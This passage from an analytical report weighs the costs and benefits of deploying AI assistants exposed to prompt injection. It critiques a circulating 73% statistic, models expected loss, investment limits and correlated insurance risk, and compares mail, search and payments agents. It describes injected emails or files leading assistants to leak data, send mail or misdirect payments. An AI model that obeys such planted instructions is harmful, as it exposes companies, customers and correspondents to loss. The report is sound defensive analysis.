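The attribution to OWASP looks wrong. OWASP's *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps* describes and ranks types of risk but doesn't present audit results. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP also notes in its 2026 list how few injection incidents are on record. This doesn't disprove the 73% figure, since a weakness can be common without causing many incidents. But it would be odd for OWASP to stress the small number of incidents if it had audits showing that most deployments were affected.

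The claim also changes as it spreads. Prem AI's *Prompt Injection Attacks in 2025* repeats it almost word for word. Hive Security makes a stronger claim, that 73% of deployments assessed in 2025 contained "exploitable" vulnerabilities. ENERGENAI credits OWASP's 2026 list, but published its article before OWASP released that list in August. Intelligibberish (2026) credits Vectra. Obsidian Security uses nearly the same sentence as Vectra and also credits OWASP, but gives no number.

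Two other pages, SoftwareSeni and AI for Orgs' *AI Security Threat Report* (2026), credit the 73% figure to the networking company Cisco. The second names Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026*, which could conceivably be the source. But Vectra cites the same Cisco report for other figures and still credits the 73% to OWASP, so somebody may have credited the number to Cisco because it appeared near Cisco's name. SoftwareSeni also mentions a 73.2% attack success rate, which a writer could have turned into "over 73%" of deployments, although this is only a guess.

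Even in a genuine audit, the auditors would need to define "appears in". It could mean that they found planted text, that they got an assistant to obey an injection, or that the assistant had no particular defence. The result would also depend on how hard they tried. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, attackers broke every model, so a persistent enough auditor might report close to 100%.

The accompanying statistics are no more reliable. Prem AI and Hive Security both say that only 34.7% of organisations have dedicated defences against prompt injection, while ENERGENAI puts the share at 67%. Nobody has described the samples behind any of these numbers, so they are a poor basis for a company to estimate its own risk.

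## Weighing the benefits of deployment against the risk

A company should deploy an assistant when the yearly benefit exceeds the cost of protection plus the loss it can expect from attacks. It is hard to estimate that loss and to decide whose losses to count.

### Estimating the expected loss

The expected loss for a year is the product of four numbers:

expected loss = *N* × *q* × *r* × *L*

- *N* is the number of hostile items the assistant reads in a year, such as emails that contain an injection.
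- *q* is the compliance rate, the chance that the model follows the instruction in one of them.
- *r* is the chance that a model which complies can reach a harmful tool or an outbound path.
- *L* is the average loss per harmful event.

Attackers largely determine *N*, and the model's developer largely determines *q*. A company that buys a model has much more control over *r* and *L*, because it chooses which tools and data to connect to the model.

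Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gives 100 employees a mail assistant. Each employee saves an hour a week for 45 weeks, and an hour is worth $40, so the time saved is worth $180,000. The company turns half of that time into useful work, a benefit of $90,000. Licences and protection cost $30,000, so the assistant pays for itself only if the expected loss stays below $60,000.

The assistant reads 500 hostile emails a year. It can send mail without approval, so half of all compliances do harm, and each harmful event costs $200,000. If the model complies 1% of the time, the expected loss is

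500 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $500,000

The company shouldn't deploy if it expects two or three harmful events a year, because each one loses it $200,000 and the product's yearly benefit is only $60,000. If the model complies with 0.1% of injected instructions, the company can expect one event every four years and an average loss of $50,000 a year, which leaves a gain of $10,000. The break-even compliance rate is $60,000 ÷ (500 × 0.5 × $200,000), or 0.12%.

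Suppose the company lets the assistant save drafts but not send them, and blocks outside images and links. This cuts *r* from 50% to 2%, but losing automatic replies cuts the yearly benefit by $20,000. The break-even compliance rate rises to 2%, about 17 times as high as before.

| Compliance rate | Yearly result, sends mail itself | Yearly result, drafts only |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$2,440,000 | −$60,000 |
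| 1% | −$440,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $38,000 |
| 0.01% | $55,000 | $39,800 |

The drafts-only version does better until the compliance rate falls to about 0.04%. Below that, automatic replies are worth more than the extra protection.

Published attack success rates fall on both sides of these break-even points. Schneier quotes figures from Anthropic's July 2026 card, in which a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks were much better than most injections on the public web, so ordinary hostile mail should succeed less often. An attack perfected on a private copy of the product could succeed far more often.

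An average compliance rate can hide this difference. Suppose 490 of the 500 hostile emails are crude and work 0.01% of the time, while ten are skilled and work 5% of the time. The average is 0.11%, just below the break-even point for the version that sends mail. But the ten skilled emails account for about 91% of the expected loss. A scanner that caught every crude email and missed the skilled ones would reduce the loss by only 9%.

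The inputs are also very uncertain, because nobody has published a count of injections in ordinary mailboxes. If *N* could be anywhere from 50 to 5,000 and *q* from 0.01% to 1%, the expected loss for the version that sends mail ranges from $500 to $5 million. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for setting a budget. Cutting *r* from 50% to 2% reduces the expected loss 25-fold, whatever the other three numbers are.

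### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats the number of hostile emails as fixed, but attackers send more when attacks pay. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, model an attacker who can keep trying. Each attempt costs the attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, and a success is worth *G*. A rational attacker doesn't attack at all if *s* is at or below

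1 − e^(−*c*/*G*)

which is roughly *c*/*G* when attempts are cheap. If a success is worth $20,000 and an attempt costs $20, the threshold is about 0.1%. If automation cuts the cost of an attempt to 20 cents, the threshold falls to about 0.001%.

Until a defence reaches that threshold, the attacker can partly offset it by trying more often. In Ebel and Mitra's numerical example, where *G* is ten times *c*, halving the success rate of each attempt from 75% to 37.5% reduces the overall chance of a breach only from about 93% to 79%. Halving a model's compliance rate may likewise reduce a company's losses by much less than half.

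Their model assumes that attempts are independent and take equal effort. Injection attempts often resemble each other, so a long series of failures is more informative than it would be if they were independent. The effort also varies, because an attacker may spend weeks developing a method and then send it to each new victim with almost no further work.

One method can therefore work against every customer of a product at once. Imagine 1,000 companies that each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, about ten companies lose that amount in a typical year. If all 1,000 depend on the same flaw, they lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and a combined $1 billion in the other year. The expected yearly loss per company is $10,000 in both cases, so the formula doesn't reflect this difference.

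Companies rely on vendors and insurers that may be unable to help everyone at once. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* reports that Kevin Kalinich, a managing director at the insurance broker Aon, believes insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million but not a thousand or more linked claims at once. The insurer Chubb warns in a guide for customers that AI may make losses "more correlated and systemic". According to the Marketing AI Institute, Chubb has agreed to cover some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents, in which one model failure affects many clients. A company with such a policy could be uninsured for the kind of incident it most needs cover for.

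Rare losses can also be ruinous. A 0.1% yearly chance of losing $50 million has the same expected cost as losing $200,000 every four years, which is $50,000 a year. A company with $2 million in reserves could survive the smaller losses but not the large one. Specialist AI liability policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, so insurance may cover only part of such a loss. The company should first decide how large a loss it could survive, then keep the assistant away from any data or tool that could cause a larger one. The expected-loss calculation is useful only for the risks that remain.

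### How much to spend on protection

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, gave the standard model of how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds without further spending, and *L* the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack. (This *L* differs from the one above.) After the company spends *z*, an attack succeeds with probability *S*(*z*, *v*). The net benefit of the spending is

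[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] *L* − *z*

The company should keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of functions *S*, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss *vL*.

In the invented example, the assistant that sends mail has an expected loss of $50,000 at a compliance rate of 0.1%, so the company should spend at most about $18,400 more on protection. The best amount may be lower. In a simple member of the first family,

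*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* / (*αz* + 1)

where *α* measures how effective the spending is. If the first $10,000 halves the chance of a breach, the best amount is about $12,400, which leaves an expected loss of about $22,400. If halving the chance would take $100,000, the company should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would prevent only 50 cents of loss.

The result depends on assumptions, some of which fit prompt injection better than others. The model covers one company in one period, facing a single threat whose likelihood doesn't depend on the company's defences. The company is risk-neutral (it cares only about average outcomes), and no loss is catastrophic. Each extra dollar buys a little more security, with diminishing returns and no fixed costs. Filters and testing roughly fit this pattern, but removing an assistant's ability to send mail is a single large step whose main drawback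 is that the assistant becomes less useful.

Gordon and Loeb also assume that enough spending can make a breach as unlikely as the company wants, which no developer can promise for injection. But they show that the 37% limit still holds for the first family when spending can't remove part of the risk.

The 37% limit is less reliable when attackers adapt. Ebel and Mitra find that a company facing the persistent attacker they model should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model suggests. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to Gordon and Loeb's model, reports that mathematicians have extended the limit to many more functions and that other researchers have found cases where it fails.

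The rule also leaves out harm to outsiders. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) found that counting such harm raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of the outsiders' expected loss. If the $50,000 loss to the company came with a $150,000 loss to its customers and correspondents, the limit would rise from $18,400 to about $73,600. A company could therefore follow the original rule correctly and still spend much too little.

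In the second family of functions, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the company is better off spending its money elsewhere. For existing records, that may mean accepting the risk. A company planning an assistant has the cheaper option of not connecting those records to it.

### The case for caution

The break-even rates above include only the company's own losses. Suppose each harmful event costs the company $200,000 and also costs outsiders, who gain nothing from the assistant, $300,000. Including both losses lowers the break-even compliance rate for the version that sends mail from 0.12% to about 0.05%. At a rate of 0.1%, the company would still make money, but the combined losses to the company and outsiders would exceed the assistant's benefit.

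Some of this harm is also permanent. Nobody can make a leaked diagnosis or merger plan secret again, though compensation may help the person affected. By contrast, a company can replace a stolen password within minutes, and a bank can sometimes recover a payment.

When a deployment could cause permanent harm, waiting can be worthwhile even if deploying now would be profitable on average. Suppose an assistant brings in $60,000 a year for two years, but has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cost $1 million in the first year, after which the company would switch the assistant off. Researchers will reveal any such flaw by the end of that year.

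- If the company deploys now, its average result is 0.9 × $120,000 + 0.1 × ($60,000 − $1,000,000), or $14,000.
- If it waits a year and deploys only if no flaw appears, its average result is 0.9 × $60,000, or $54,000.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, a new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that have adopted it can't switch back. Adopting gradually is best for society because the risk looks smaller with each year that passes without a disaster. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt too quickly. If the damage would be large and grow with the technology's abilities, faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman caution that these results depend on their assumptions. The harm from a mail assistant would also be much smaller than the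 disasters they model.

The history of SQL injection suggests that waiting to deploy can be worthwhile, though developers then had a real fix to adopt. Prompt injection may never have one, so it is more realistic for a company to wait for a lower attack rate or a better-designed product. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and accepts that language models may be unsuitable for some uses.

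In December 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner advised that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future to minimize risk exposure", as quoted in Thurrott's *Gartner*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that the firm thought the default settings put user experience ahead of security. Its concerns included indirect injection, stolen credentials, mistaken purchases, and employees who might have the browser complete their cybersecurity training.

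Blocking a product minimises the risk from it, but a company also has to consider the benefits it gives up. The advice to block browser agents was a sensible default when they were new and few had been through serious outside testing. A year later it is too broad. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, safeguards stopped almost every browser attack, although the attackers had not adapted to them. According to AllMind, security practitioners consider blanket bans unsustainable and recommend assessing each service instead. However, outside researchers were still finding serious flaws in several browser products in September 2026, so a ban remains reasonable for staff whose browsers are logged in to payroll or patient records.

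### The case for going ahead

The best evidence of what a company loses by delaying deployment is a randomised experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months and gave half of them access. Those with access spent an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, a figure that includes people who rarely or never used the tool. For workers who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31%. In a 2026 update, described in Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, the average saving was about 1.4 hours for everyone offered access.

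Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but random assignment and automatic records of time use make the result fairly credible. It doesn't show that the firms earned more. Time spent in meetings didn't change, and the researchers found no clear sign that workers had taken on new tasks.

The experiment took place in 2023 and 2024, when Copilot's email features mainly summarised messages, answered questions and drafted replies. Workers therefore saved this time without an assistant that sent mail by itself. This weakens the argument that companies must accept the riskiest features to gain anything, and supports starting with a drafts-only version. (EchoLeak showed that even such a product can leak data if it displays outside images.)

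Attack rates are also falling, which favours deploying sooner because the risk should be lower later. But attackers improve too, so a company shouldn't count an expected improvement as a benefit before it happens.

Employees make mistakes too, and companies still give them email even though attackers frequently target them with phishing to steal their credentials (Gartner, 2025). A fair assessment compares work done with the assistant to the same work done without it, which a company could do by sending mock attacks in both cases. An assistant that screens out scams might even reduce the total risk.

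An assistant's mistakes partly add to those of employees, who can still fall for phishing after the company installs it. The same malicious email may also work on every copy of an assistant, whereas a scam that fools one employee may not fool the next. Companies already limit the damage from human error with controls such as requiring two people to approve large payments, and they shouldn't drop these because software now does the first person's job.

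Withholding an approved tool doesn't eliminate the risk, because some employees will use unapproved ones. Suppose a ban led 20 of the 100 employees to connect their work mail to personal assistants, each carrying five times the risk of the approved assistant. The expected loss would be the same as if all 100 used the approved assistant, but only 20 employees would have an assistant and the company would have no logs. These numbers are also invented, but a company can check its network records for visits to AI services before it decides. A limited approved assistant will often be safer than a ban that employees ignore.

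Security economists have also found that reacting to attacks can be a sound strategy. Böhme and Moore (2010) simulated a company that doesn't know which of its weaknesses attackers will find easiest to exploit. With moderate uncertainty, buying all its protection in advance earned a return of 31.2% on security spending. Buying some protection in advance and adding more after attacks earned 52.8%, although attacks then succeeded in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%. Rubinstein, Sundararajan and colleagues (2009) found that reactive security can compete with proactive security if the defender learns from past attacks and doesn't overreact to the latest one.

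This approach requires a company to notice attacks and survive them. In Böhme and Moore's simulation, a successful attack on an asset worth $1 million costs $25,000, and they count only the company's own losses. A leak from a vendor's servers may go unnoticed, and a single theft of patient records may be too harmful to treat as a lesson.

The two sides also disagree about how people learn of harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns over time, even if few people use the technology. Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that some harms are discovered only through use, so waiting would not reveal them.

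Gans's model has two periods. Full use brings a benefit *b* in each, and if the technology is harmful, it also causes damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The chance that it is harmful is *μ*, and *δ* is the weight given to the second period. If society can easily stop using the technology, adopting it fully at once is worthwhile when

*μ* ≤ (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*)

Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the derivation gives a plus. With *b* = 1, *d* = 3 and *δ* = 0.9, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 49% chance of harm, compared with 33% if nobody could learn from use. If adoption is irreversible, immediate full adoption is best only up to about a 21% chance of harm, and partial adoption is better somewhat above that.

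A company can learn about prompt injection flaws in widely used products by waiting for researchers' reports and public contests to reveal them. But nobody outside the company will test its particular combination of mailbox, database and permissions, so it has to test that itself, through red-teaming or a small trial. A trial should be easy to reverse, which means using data whose exposure the company and everyone else could tolerate. Even then, a trial without incidents is weak evidence that the product is safe, because attackers may not bother with a product that has 20 users.

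### Four products compared

| Product | Who can plant text | Most serious loss | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public question-answering bot | Anyone | Wrong or embarrassing answers | Deploy, with public information only |
| Internal document search | Suppliers, applicants and staff | Confidential files | Deploy once outbound paths are closed |
| Mail agent | Anyone with an employee's address | Private correspondence and stolen accounts | Start with drafts only |
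| Payments agent | Anyone who can send an invoice | Money, up to any fixed limit | Deploy only with strict limits |

A public question-answering bot faces the most attacks, because anyone can type into it and see the reply at once. If it has no tools and can read only published pages, a hijacked bot has no private data to leak. Suppose users send it 10,000 hostile messages a year, the model follows 5% of them, and one in 1,000 of those leads to a complaint that costs $5,000. The expected loss is only $2,500 a year, although a 5% compliance rate would be disastrous in a mail agent. The company may still be liable for wrong answers, as Air Canada was. This estimate no longer applies if the bot can look up orders. In that case, it should have only the permissions of the logged-in customer.

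Internal document search receives fewer hostile items, but each successful attack could expose much more. Outsiders write many of a company's files, including CVs, contracts and supplier reports, and an employee could plant text to reach a colleague's documents. Blocking outside links and images inconveniences users little, since they use the tool to find things inside the company. If the tool has that protection and can open only the files that the employee using it may open, most companies have good reason to deploy it. They should leave out the few collections, such as legal advice or planned redundancies, where the harm from one leak would outweigh the benefit of years of saved time.

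A mail agent that reads outsiders' messages, searches old ones and sends replies by itself has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The rate at which it follows injected instructions has to be extremely low, and a company has no reliable way to measure that rate for a targeted attack. If the agent only drafts replies for a person to send, the company avoids much of this problem and probably keeps most of the benefit. The company could later allow automatic replies in narrow cases, such as confirming receipt with a fixed sentence, where the model can't choose the recipient or the wording.

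Losses from a payments agent are the easiest to cap, even though the agent seems the most dangerous. Suppose ordinary code lets the agent pay only approved accounts, up to $2,000 a day in total, and an employee checks the payments every five working days. However many injections succeed, the agent can't misdirect more than $10,000 before the employee checks. The company can also replace lost money, but it can't restore a correspondent's privacy. The limits work only if the agent can't change them or add a payee.

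Without such limits, a lower compliance rate wouldn't make the agent safe, because a forged invoice can work without an injection. David C's advice not to use a language model is right for products like an agent that can pay any amount to any account based on an email.
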